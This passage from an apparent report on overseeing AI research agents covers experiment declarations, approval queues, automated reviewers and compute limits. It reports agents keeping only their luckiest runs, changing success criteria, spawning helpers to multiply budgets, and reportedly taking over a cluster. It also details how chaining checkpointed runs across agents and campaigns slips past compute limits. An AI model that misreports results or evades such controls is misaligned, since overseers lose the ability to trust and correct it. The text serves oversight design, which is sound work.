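By that principle, a right should belong to a task, not to an agent's lasting identity. Agents' credentials should expire and be non-transferable, and the organisation should check them again when the underlying model changes. In the invented laboratory, the right to read the database would end with the repair campaign. If the agent kept it for the full 12 weeks between reviews, a later campaign could inherit it without anyone deciding that it should.

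Manheim and Homewood explain why preset limits are not enough on their own. Such limits work for a car's fuel injector because engineers can describe every relevant situation in advance. They fail where the context changes or the range of possible actions is open-ended. Research is meant to produce situations that nobody has described, so permissions are a poor way to decide whether an experiment should happen, though they can limit the damage it does.

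### Relaxing approval as agents prove reliable

The companion report's tenth principle is human oversight. Because people cannot approve every action of agents that work through long chains of steps, the report proposes graduated autonomy, in which people start with closer control and relax the approval requirements once an agent has shown that it is reliable. How much control remains depends on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. People can approve some actions beforehand, review others in batches and monitor the rest as they run, with help from AI systems. Bengio and colleagues also cite Singapore's national framework for AI agents, which asks organisations to require a person's approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and outlier behaviour, and at boundaries that users have set.

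Some evidence suggests that experienced people already work like this. In Anthropic's data on how customers use its agents, which the companion report cites, experienced users approved actions automatically more often than newcomers did, but also interrupted the agents more often. This is encouraging where one person watches a few agents, but less so in a laboratory that runs an experiment every two minutes, where there may be nobody watching when an agent needs to be interrupted.

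A good record is also limited evidence that an agent is safe. An agent that causes a serious failure in one experiment out of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of completing its first 100 experiments without one. The record also covers only the kind of work the agent has done, so a laboratory that relaxes approval for small repair models has learned little about large ones. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory and acknowledge that governance lags behind the way organisations grant and adjust autonomy. Their controls cover agents that malfunction or are compromised or misused, but not agents that effectively pursue goals of their own.

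### A decision table

The invented laboratory could combine all three units by sorting proposals on four properties. The thresholds are invented too.

| Property | Permission is enough | Agenda approval is enough | A person reviews the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Staff can delete every output | Staff can undo the effects with some work, and nothing leaves the laboratory | Nobody can undo the effects, or outputs leave the laboratory |
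| Novelty | An earlier experiment with one setting changed | Approved methods in a new combination | A method, tool or kind of data that the agenda does not cover |
| Possible harm | A wasted run | A wrong result that later experiments build on | Injury, a security breach or a dangerous capability |
| Cost | Up to 10 processor-hours | Up to 1,000 processor-hours | More than 1,000 processor-hours |

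The strictest row decides. Averaging the rows would let a low price make up for a serious hazard, and dangerous experiments can be cheap.

An agent that wants to repeat last week's training run with a different learning rate, the setting that controls how much a model changes at each training step, can go ahead on a permission alone. The run needs five processor-hours, staff can delete the result, and a failure wastes only the run.

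A second agent asks to train the same small model on 2,000 working exploits, to see whether studying attacks makes it better at repairing software. The training would use eight processor-hours, and staff could delete the model afterwards, so a permission would be enough according to two rows of the table. But the agenda covers only corrected programs, and the model might learn to attack software. A person therefore spends 90 minutes reviewing the proposal and may ask for a locked-down environment or refuse.

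The third proposal is the software-repair experiment from the beginning of the running example, with its extra set of corrected programs. It uses approved methods and 200 processor-hours, and the worst outcome anyone expects is a misleading result, so agenda approval is enough. Yet it produced a model with twice the expected ability to find exploitable holes. The table sorts proposals by foreseeable harm, and nobody foresaw this one. Reviewers can partly correct for this when they approve the agenda, by requiring that every model trained under it takes the same security test and that the approval lapses if a score exceeds the baseline by more than a set margin. Under those terms, the doubled score would have suspended the agenda that night, and the larger model the agent planned to train next would have had to wait for a person's decision.

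## Writing an experiment declaration before launch

Suspending an agenda because its security score doubled works only if the agent was required to run the security test and somebody knew the normal score. An experiment declaration sets the required test and records the normal score in advance. The agent files the declaration, and software checks it against the agenda's limits before releasing any processors.

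The closest precedent is preregistration, in which medical researchers and psychologists commit to a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. This is mainly meant to stop them from choosing a hypothesis or analysis after seeing the results. Agents need the same restraint, but a declaration used for risk review must also describe what could go wrong.

### The fields and the reasons for them

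The form starts with the question and the parent agenda. A reviewer needs the question to judge whether the method suits it. The launch software uses the agenda to determine which limits apply and whether the approval is still valid.

The model, the data and the code each need an exact identifier. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies of how AI agents behave. It asks researchers to name the dated version of a model, because a provider may change how a model behaves without changing its name. A laboratory can also store a hash of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. If anyone edits the file, the hash no longer matches.

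The agent lists the tools and network connections it needs so that the system can grant only those. The compute ceiling limits how much compute a faulty run can waste and exposes an experiment that is growing unnoticed.

The expected result should be a numerical range, because almost any outcome can be described as "better performance". *DAGLoop* (2026) describes an automated research system that sets a numerical pass mark for each test before running it. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents also record how probable they think each hypothesis is, and why, in a log that nobody can overwrite.

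For risk review, the most important part of the declaration is the list of capabilities that training might change. The agent must write this list and name a test for each capability, so that an increase like the one in the software-repair experiment is measured.

Stop conditions determine when the system halts a run, and they can also prevent an agent from finishing too early. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), software rejects an agent's claim of success if the agent has not reached its target. An agent that has not reached its target may stop only after at least six experiments that together have explored at least four different settings.

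The responsible person answers for the experiment and takes the call if something goes wrong.

Two more fields guard against selective reporting. One is the number of planned runs, which would have exposed the agents in Anthropic's April project that kept only their luckiest run. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) propose that if 20 of 24 planned runs succeed, the record must account for all 24. The other field lists the trials the agent has already run. Vaccaro asks for this list because a researcher may have chosen to register a design that had already produced the hoped-for result.

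### A declaration in full

The agent in the invented laboratory wants to fine-tune its repair model, which means training an existing model further on new data. Its declaration might look like this, with every entry invented:

| Field | Entry | Software refuses the launch if | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does training on 30,000 extra corrected programs help the small repair model fix more faults? | The field is empty, or the same experiment is already on record | Whether this experiment can answer it |
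| Parent agenda | Software repair, version 3 | The agenda has expired or is under suspension | Whether the question belongs there |
| Model | Repair-small, checkpoint 14, with its hash | The hash does not match, or the agenda does not list the model | Whether the model needs a more secure environment |
| Data | Corrected-programs, version 2; 1,000 separate faulty programs for the test; both with hashes | A hash does not match, or the two sets share files | What else the data could teach the model |
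| Code | Commit 7e2b91 | The code at launch differs from that version | Whether the code does what the question requires |
| Planned runs | Five, from random seeds 1 to 5, all reported | The launch request has a different number | Whether five are enough |
| Earlier trials | Two short ones, which repaired 398 and 409 faults | The laboratory's records contain others | Whether the agent chose this design because a trial went well |
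| Tools and network | Training cluster, read access to the two datasets, no internet | The agenda allows less, or the sandbox would grant more | Whether the agent needs them all |
| Compute ceiling | 200 processor-hours, 40 for each run | The agenda has less than that left | Whether the answer is worth the cost |
| Expected result | 404 to 420 faults repaired on average, against 400 now | Either end of the range or the baseline is missing | Whether the range is plausible and narrow enough |
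| Capabilities that could change | Finding security holes: 40 to 60 in the standard test, against 50 now | The run plan does not include the test | Whether other capabilities belong on the list |
| Stop conditions | A run reaches its ceiling or tries to open a network connection; the model finds more than 60 holes | The system cannot measure a condition | Whether they would trigger early enough |
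| Responsible person | Ruth Hallam, who owns the agenda | She has not accepted the role, or is away with no deputy | Whether she knows the work well enough |

The model in the running example repaired 412 faults, 3 per cent above the baseline, which is inside the declared range. It found 100 holes, twice the baseline, which is far outside the declared range, so that result would go to a person.

### What launch checks can and cannot do

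Software can enforce a rule like those in the third column without understanding the experiment. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) describes a command that starts an experiment only if the protocol matches the stored copy byte for byte. The year-long simulated research in *SlowLab* (2026) would not start unless the hashes of 167 files matched. That lock did not cover the preregistration documents, whose hashes the researchers recorded only afterwards. A laboratory should lock the declaration together with the code.

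In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) counted how often such checks stopped an agent that was choosing measurements on a chemistry instrument. Software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, including three requests to measure a sample already in the queue. They note that their checks control which actions reach the instrument and do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

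An AI system can handle some of the judgement. In *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems design experiments, a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8 reads each experiment description before the experiment runs. It rejects any description so vague that the agent writing the code would have to make research decisions itself. Its verdicts matched the researchers' in all 30 test cases. The test was small, and a monitor that erred one time in ten would still get all 30 right about 4 per cent of the time. The monitor also only had to judge whether descriptions were complete, which is much easier than foreseeing that repair training could teach a model to attack software.

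An experiment can also match its declaration and still give a wrong result. Otterson's first analysis found that an AI critic from a different company caught far more software defects (p < 10⁻⁶⁵). The apparent difference came from an output length limit that had silently cut off the wordier model's replies. A review of the finished analysis found the error after fifteen experimental cells had run under the locked protocol, and the corrected comparison showed no detectable difference.

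### Amendments

Researchers often have good reasons to change a plan, so a laboratory needs a proper way to record changes. Liu and colleagues' campaign lacked one because the interface could not amend an approved campaign. A researcher approved a limit of 20 injections into the instrument and, about 20 minutes later, raised it to 30 so that the agent could measure every sample. The new limit went straight into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step.

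In the invented laboratory, an agent may log a change and carry on if the change doesn't add risk or alter what the result means. For example, it may move files, restart a crashed run with the same seed, lower its compute ceiling or add a security test. It must file a new declaration before it uses a different model, dataset, test or method, gains a tool or network connection, raises the ceiling, adds runs or loosens a stop condition. It may never change the expected range after seeing a result. As with agendas, software compares each change with the original version.

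Some settings are hard to classify. Waks and Glocker's example is batch size, the number of examples a model processes in each training step. It looks like an engineering detail, but changing it can change what the model learns. They want each plan to state in advance whether such a setting may vary.

*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar rules to agents that analyse brain scans. When an analysis fails a check, the agent may propose follow-ups, but software rejects any that change the question, the predicted direction of the effect, the datasets or the pass marks, or that stop adjusting for a factor in the original plan. Each attempt also makes the statistical test stricter, so an agent cannot reach a significant result simply by trying often enough.

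If every change needed an amendment, the paperwork would soon overwhelm the reviewers. Otterson's experiment had only 15 cells but needed ten numbered amendments and another for a prompt template. Even with one amendment per experiment, the invented laboratory would file 5,000 a week. A declaration can avoid many amendments by including rules for adapting the experiment. Vaccaro's example is a study that will give the AI agents more context if they score below 20 per cent in the pilot, and harder questions if they score above 90 per cent. With such rules, an agent that revises its method 20 times in a night could work under one declaration.

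The timing of an amendment matters as much as its content. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), researchers preregistered five runs of an automated research system, leaving out an earlier pilot. After seeing three results, they changed the plan to count the pilot as the first run. They disclosed the change and its timing, so readers can take both into account.

### What preregistration shows about forms

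Medicine and psychology have used preregistration long enough to reveal its weak points. In 2009, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues compared 323 published trials from three medical fields with their entries in trial registers. Of these trials, 28 per cent had no registration, and another 12 per cent were registered without a clear main outcome. Of the 147 trials that had registered a clear outcome on time, 31 per cent had a discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes.

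The record in psychology was worse. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked all 27 studies published with a preregistration badge in one leading journal between February 2015 and November 2017. Two followed their plans exactly and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one undisclosed deviation, and nine of those disclosed none of their deviations. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four (28 per cent) of the manuscripts it assessed had kept to the plan or disclosed every change. It lists vague plans among the reasons researchers deviate.

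These samples are small, and a deviation often improves a study. But they suggest that people will not reliably report when they depart from a form, even when they know anyone can look up the form. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with less selective reporting, but researchers who preregister may be more careful anyway. None of this evidence is about preventing accidents or dangerous results.

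Fear of losing credibility may partly explain why deviations go unreported. In *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists, 45 per cent of those who had never preregistered worried that deviating from a plan would make their study less credible, and 17 per cent of those who had preregistered said they had experienced this problem. A laboratory could give its agents a similar incentive not to report changes if it counts logged amendments against them when deciding their permissions.

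### Machine-readable plans for AI agents

Several research systems already make agents work from structured plans. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one built by the company Analemma. A planning agent turns each research proposal into an "experiment contract" of ordered steps, and software checks its format, required fields and order. The system wrote 166 papers, and human reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 they read, so a well-formed plan doesn't guarantee sound work. The review can't show whether the contracts helped, because all the papers were written under them.

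Other systems have fields closer to those needed for risk review. The neuroimaging platform in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) starts from a list of allowed actions, a budget, the expected output files and a stopping rule. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) adds risks and expected outcomes, with separate agents for the method, the resources and the statistics. These systems are exceptions, and the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) lists preregistering the main comparison among the steps current systems most often omit.

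Wei and colleagues provide the best measurement. They tested their system on 489 claims about the brain, including 150 with deliberate flaws. The system locks the analysis plan before reading any outcome data, and fixed rules then decide whether the agent may report the finding. It wrongly supported at most 3 per cent of the flawed claims, compared with 23 to 38 per cent for the alternatives, but it recovered no more than 61 per cent of the claims the scientific literature supports. These results reflect the combined effect of the locked plan and the rules, and they concern which findings to report, not which experiments to launch.

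No AI developer appears to have published results from using declarations to decide which experiments its agents may launch. Anthropic's August study, which used frozen papers, came closest, but its cheating rate reflects all the study's controls combined, so it doesn't show how much the papers contributed.

### When the agent that writes the form also does the work

An agent can fill in its own form carelessly or dishonestly. Tang and colleagues warn that an agent that both runs an experiment and reports on it can add experiments, change the success criteria or declare success on incomplete results, and that these changes are hard to detect afterwards. An agent could also explore first and then declare only the version that worked. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can do the same, but argues that a record of earlier trials makes the deception riskier.

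Separating planning from execution helps. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), one agent writes the hypothesis and plan but cannot run anything, and another runs the experiment. If both agents use the same model, though, they may overlook the same dangers.

Even a self-written declaration gives the laboratory something definite to compare with the record. Waks and Glocker explain why this matters. Suppose two experiments produce identical folders of results, with no security test in either. If only one experiment's plan required the test, only that experiment is at fault, but nobody can tell which one it is from the folders.

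They illustrated the point with eight pairs of study records, each with a clean version and one with a planted fault. A simple program with access to the approved plans caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Eighteen AI judges read the records without the plans. At least 16 flagged each fault that left a visible contradiction, such as a file whose hash did not match. But only two noticed a missing description of how the data had been split, and only one noticed a missing results file.

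Waks and Glocker acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. They wrote the faults themselves, gave the program a specific rule for each one and told the judges to abstain when they lacked information. The test supports the modest conclusion that a checker can't notice what is missing without the plan. No one has yet tested whether agents do better research under such plans.

The comparison also fails if the agent can edit either the declaration or the record. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) relied on a time-stamped plan stored in its authors' own code repository, which they consider weaker than registration with an outside body. The invented laboratory could keep declarations on a system that only staff outside the research team can change.

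Even then, an agent can match its declaration by leaving security holes off the list of capabilities. The agenda's owner should therefore write the minimum list, which agents may extend but not shorten. Waks and Glocker also warn that an agent rewarded for compliance may propose narrow studies whose plans are trivial to satisfy. An agent could also predict a range too wide to miss, such as 0 to 1,000 repaired faults. The laboratory could ask for ranges that should contain nine in ten results, then look for agents whose results almost never fall outside them.

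## Running the approval queue

A declaration that passes the launch checks still needs someone or something to approve it. The queue's rules determine who decides, in what order, and what happens when no decision comes.

### Who decides, and in what order

Most proposals should never reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way of sorting agents' actions. Software first applies the rules that forbid some actions, then the rules that allow low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. The bans come first because an action can match both sets of rules. In the invented laboratory, one rule may allow an agent to start small training runs while another forbids any run with an internet connection. If the agent proposes a small run with a connection, the software refuses it.

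The simplest approach is to review the remaining proposals in order of arrival, which gives an agent nothing to gain by calling its work urgent. Reviewers could instead read the riskiest first. This lets them read the hardest cases while they are alert, but it does not directly prevent accidents, because a proposal does no harm while it waits. If 600 proposals arrive each week and reviewers can read 400, the 200 least risky never get a decision under this order. The laboratory could reserve one review in five for the oldest proposal, but that would spread the delay across more proposals without reducing the backlog. Running experiments that a monitor has flagged belong ahead of all proposals, because they can do harm while they wait for review.

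People also disagree about which proposals are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three AI personas with different attitudes to risk labelled 125 actions by coding agents. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers may agree more or less. Either way, a laboratory should let software assign the risk level from a written table, so that a proposal's place in the queue doesn't depend on who is on duty.

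### Reviewing in batches

Twenty proposals that differ in only one setting would take ten hours to review separately. A reviewer could approve them as one campaign in perhaps 45 minutes, if software has already compared the files and removed any that differ in other ways. The reviewer also sees the total compute the 20 would use.

People may think harder about a whole plan than about its steps. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The comparison is loose, because users may reject a harmless plan as a matter of taste.

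A batch also needs a readable summary. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files; some reports involved both. A reviewer who sees only the name of a training script can't tell what it will affect either. The summary should name the data the script reads, the model it changes and where the outputs go.

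### When nobody answers

The invented laboratory's agents work day and night. Keeping one reviewer on duty for all 168 hours of the week would use 84 per cent of the reviewers' time, so on most nights nobody will be there. An unanswered proposal should therefore not run, though the agent can continue with approved work. If the proposal is still unanswered after two working days, it passes to a deputy. After a week it expires, and the agent must refile it because the model or the baseline may have changed.

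The record should list unanswered requests separately from refused ones. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an automated reviewer that makes this distinction. According to its documentation, *Auto-review*, when a review times out, the system tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. If a laboratory logged timeouts as refusals, its refusal rate would rise whenever reviewers were busy, and managers might conclude that the agents had become more reckless.

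### Appeals, emergencies and exemptions

A refusal can be wrong, so there has to be a way to challenge it. In Codex, a user can approve one recently refused action for a single retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the retry still goes through the automated reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that type of refusal. The invented laboratory could adapt this for experiments by letting the agenda's owner appeal to a different reviewer with new information. A successful appeal would cover only the declaration in question.

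Appeals need a limit. If a reviewer wrongly approves a bad proposal one time in ten, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that files the proposal three times has a 27 per cent chance of at least one approval. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code's automated reviewer hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. When no user is present, the system ends the process.

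Some experiments can't wait for the queue. If an agent has sent data out of the laboratory, engineers may need to rerun its last experiment that night, in isolation, to find out how. A laboratory could borrow the research boards' exception for immediate hazards. An emergency launch must reduce a danger that already exists, so a conference deadline or an idle cluster doesn't qualify. Two named people who do not own the agenda approve it, the approval lapses after 24 hours, and a reviewer reads the full declaration the next working day. If emergencies happen every week, either the queue is too slow or people are defining emergencies too broadly.

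Nobody should be able to skip the queue by rank. Senior researchers tend to propose the largest and least familiar experiments, which need review most.

Stopping an experiment should not require waiting in the queue. Reid and colleagues argue that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools, undo staged actions or return the system to manual control. Otherwise people can approve work but cannot meaningfully intervene in it. The stop signal must also reach any agents that the stopped agent started. In the invented laboratory, any reviewer could halt any experiment, and restarting it would require an ordinary approval.

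### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people approve so many harmless requests that they stop reading them. Claude Code's users accepted 93 per cent of its permission prompts when Anthropic described its automated reviewer, and 97 per cent by August 2026. These rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too.

Anthropic ran a controlled test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester decided. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), regardless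 of session length.

Fatigue explains only part of this result, since the testers missed five in six dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. They also had nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding real systems may do better. Anthropic published the test to justify making its automated reviewer the default. Still, these reservations probably don't explain the whole gap between the testers and the automated reviewer. The reviewer also caught 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, so adding a hurried person would have raised the number caught from 937 to only 943.

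Independent evidence comes from open-source software, where *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Reviewers whose approval rate rose markedly also commented less, while those whose rate held steady commented about as much as before.

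The agents' code may have improved. The median size of the changes was flat, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so neither easier work nor general leniency explains the rise in approval of the agents' code. But Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, and they acknowledge that some of the drop in effort may have been rational. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests that the reviewers could not keep up with their work.

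Reviewers can become less careful without being tired. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts while other tasks wait. Every minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so a team that wants to minimise delay checks fewer drafts as the queue grows, and checks those less thoroughly. A well-rested reviewer whose manager measures turnaround would do the same, so rest does not help, but a manager can tell reviewers that a long queue is acceptable.

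If reviewers tire, sending them more proposals can make a laboratory less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to 20 per cent. When the system sent this reviewer 64 per cent of actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57 per cent when it sent every action. The result depends on the assumed decline, which nobody has yet measured in people reviewing agents' actions. The invented laboratory's reviewers, who see at most 40 proposals a week for half an hour each, should tire more slowly than someone clicking through 50 prompts in an afternoon.

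Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, having a second person check long streaks of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval trend beside the defects found later. Reid and colleagues also suggest setting aside some decisions for people to make themselves, which keeps their skills in use.

### Two readings of a fall in interventions

When a laboratory's staff start intervening less often, the laboratory has to work out why. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff's average interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

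On the favourable reading, the agents needed less correction, and people learned where their attention was useful. The customer data support this. The share of sessions without any manual approval rose from about 20 per cent among newcomers to over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions of experience. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5 to about 9 per cent, which would be unlikely if they had stopped watching.

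People may instead have stopped noticing problems. Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and a task can succeed even if the agent does something unsafe along the way. The two numbers also cover different work, since the success rate applies only to the hardest tasks and the intervention figure is an average over sessions. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work, and an interruption to supply a missing detail is not a safety check.

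The favourable reading is plausible for productivity, but the figures are weak evidence about risk. To assess risk, a laboratory would need to know whether its people still catch serious mistakes, which it could test, for instance, by planting faults for them to find.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

If people miss most dangerous requests, software may do better. With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a separate agent decides whether to approve requests in place of the user. Codex works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit within set folders and run local commands without asking. The reviewer sees only requests to go beyond those limits, such as using a blocked network connection, editing a file elsewhere or opening a new website.

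The reviewer receives the exact approval request and a condensed record of the session, including the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the tools it used and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can make read-only checks before approving or refusing the request with a written reason. It looks for severe or irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, searching for passwords, weakening security or deleting data, but may approve a risky action that the user explicitly asked for. It cannot widen the sandbox. After a refusal, the agent must find a materially safer method or ask the user.

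*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the load with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. In four of the refused cases the agent found a safer way, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

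Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. This measures convenience rather than accuracy, because some of the 0.9 per cent it refused may have been dangerous requests that users had approved without proper scrutiny. To measure safety, Trębacz and colleagues had to construct dangerous cases, because real traffic contained too few. The reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of those in which an agent overstepped its task, for example by deleting data irreversibly, and 99.3 per cent of those in which hidden instructions in a file or web page had hijacked the agent. On a harder set of whole sessions, it refused at least one action in 96.1 per cent.

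OpenAI says that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that testers misled it in some cases. The company does not offer it as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

Anthropic's automated reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, because an agent might otherwise produce a persuasive justification for a bad action. Anthropic also tested a version that read the agent's explanations and the tools' outputs, and it was worse at stopping agents that overstepped. An experiment's declaration is likewise mostly the agent's account of its own work, so an automated reviewer could judge the code, data and requested tools before reading the agent's stated purpose.

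Both products judge single actions, whose harm is often visible in the command itself. An experiment's harm may lie in its result, as with the repair model that learned to find security holes. Experiments are therefore harder to review automatically, and an automated reviewer would probably do worse on them than the published rates suggest.

### How many flags are right

Even an accurate reviewer raises mostly false alarms when bad experiments are rare. Suppose that 25 of the invented laboratory's 5,000 weekly experiments should be stopped. An automated reviewer flags 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest, and people read every flagged proposal:

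correct flags = 25 × 0.90 = 22.5

false alarms = 4,975 × 0.02 = 99.5

The reviewers receive 122 flags a week, and 18 per cent of them are correct. Reviewing them takes 61 hours, at 30 minutes each. Two or three bad experiments a week pass without a flag.

Each of the first five alternatives in the table changes one assumption. The last two use error rates that Anthropic measured on agents' actions, applied here to experiments as an illustration.

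| Case | Flags a week | Share that are right | Reviewer-hours | Bad experiments not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 122 | 18% | 61 | 2.5 |
| False alarms on 1% of harmless experiments | 72 | 31% | 36 | 2.5 |
| False alarms on 5% | 271 | 8% | 136 | 2.5 |
| 99% of bad experiments flagged | 124 | 20% | 62 | 0.25 |
| Only 5 bad experiments a week | 104 | 4% | 52 | 0.5 |
| 250 bad experiments a week | 320 | 70% | 160 | 25 |
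| Anthropic's fast filter: 6.6% missed, 8.5% false alarms | 446 | 5% | 223 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's full system: 17% missed, 0.4% false alarms | 41 | 51% | 20 | 4.3 |

The false-alarm rate largely determines the review workload, because nearly all experiments are harmless. Raising the share of bad experiments flagged from 90 to 99 per cent adds only about an hour of review and lets through a tenth as many. If bad experiments become rarer, review hours barely fall but nearly every flag is wrong, and people learn to dismiss flags under those conditions. The laboratory has to estimate the number of bad experiments, so the true share of correct flags could be far from 18 per cent.

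The last two rows describe successive stages of one system. Anthropic uses a fast filter that leans towards blocking, and the model then reasons more carefully about whatever the filter flags. At these rates, the second stage would save the invented laboratory about 203 reviewer-hours a week and let through between two and three more bad experiments, or roughly one for every 78 hours saved. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a bad experiment can do. The 17 per cent comes from only 52 real cases of agents overstepping, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

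A flag stops an experiment only if the reviewer agrees with it. If the reviewers in the starting case recognise 90 per cent of the 22.5 correct flags, about two more bad experiments run, nearly five in total. If they recognise only 13.6 per cent, as the paid testers did, 22 of the 25 run. Reviewers who spend half an hour on a full declaration should make far better decisions than people answering a one-click prompt, but nobody has measured how much better.

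The reviewers have 200 hours a week, and the laboratory has already committed 42 to agendas and permissions and 150 to its 100 most demanding proposals. Adding 61 hours for the flags brings the total to 253, which is 53 more than the reviewers have. A flag on one of those 100 proposals takes no extra time, so any overlap would reduce the shortfall. Without overlap, the managers would have to drop about 35 proposals from mandatory review or leave most of the flags unread.

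## Limiting the compute that agents can spend

When reviewers can't read every flagged proposal, some bad experiments will run. A compute budget limits the processor time or money that a run, an agent or an agenda may use, which restricts how far a bad experiment can get before somebody notices. Laboratories usually count processor time in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one GPU, the type of processor that does most AI work. The invented laboratory's processor-hours are GPU-hours, and its cluster has 500 GPUs.

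### How a scheduler enforces a limit

Agents start work on a cluster by submitting jobs to a scheduler, the program that decides which processors each job gets and for how long. To limit a single run, the scheduler multiplies the number of GPUs a job requests by the number of hours it requests, refuses the job if the product is too high, and stops any job that runs past the time it requested.

A limit per agent requires a separate login for each agent, so that the scheduler can add up the compute that agent's jobs have used. Agents can also start other agents. Unless a new agent draws on its parent's allowance, an agent could get ten times its budget by starting nine helpers.

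To enforce a limit per campaign, every job must name the campaign whose budget it uses. The scheduler should set aside the full amount a job requests when the job starts and return whatever is left at the end. Otherwise it would check ten jobs submitted in the same second against the same balance and approve them all. Many shared clusters discount past use over time to divide the machines fairly. A campaign's recorded use should not shrink in this way, because an agent could then regain its budget by waiting.

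The limit for all agents together can simply be a maximum number of GPUs that they may hold at once. The invented laboratory might set these limits:

| Limit | Invented figure | What happens at the limit | Who may raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 100 GPU-hours | The run saves its progress and stops | The agenda's owner, within the campaign's budget |
| One agent | 400 GPU-hours a week | The scheduler refuses its new jobs until the next week | The agenda's owner, within the campaign's budget |
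| One campaign | 1,000 GPU-hours | All its runs save their progress and pause | A reviewer who does not work on the agenda |
| All agents together | 300 GPUs at once | New jobs wait for a free GPU | The head of the laboratory, with the reviewers' agreement |

An agent may request a higher limit but never grant one. Any increase should go through the approval queue, unlike in the chemistry campaign, where a researcher raised the injection limit directly in the record. Pausing a run that reaches its limit is better than killing it, because killing it wastes the work already done and gives agents a reason to split their jobs into smaller ones.

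These limits hold only if agents cannot tamper with the scheduler. OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's computing clusters in July 2026, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Agents' credentials should therefore not give them access to any account that can change a limit.

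A compute limit also doesn't restrict the number of experiments. With 300 GPUs running all week, the agents have 50,400 GPU-hours, or about ten for each of their 5,000 experiments. If they halve the average compute per experiment, they can launch 10,000 without breaking any limit, and the share of experiments that reviewers cover halves.

### How a large job passes as 20 small ones

Suppose an agent needs 2,000 GPU-hours to train a model, which is 20 times the limit for one run and twice the limit for a campaign. It can train for 100 GPU-hours, save a checkpoint (a copy of the partly trained model) and submit a new run that continues from there. Twenty such runs produce much the same model as one long run.

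The campaign limit would normally stop this halfway. But if five agents share the runs and charge them to four campaigns, each agent uses 400 GPU-hours and each campaign 500. The job stays within every limit in the table, and no person reviews it.

To catch this, the scheduler has to add up spending along the lineage:

lineage total = GPU-hours of this run + GPU-hours of every earlier run it builds on, each counted once

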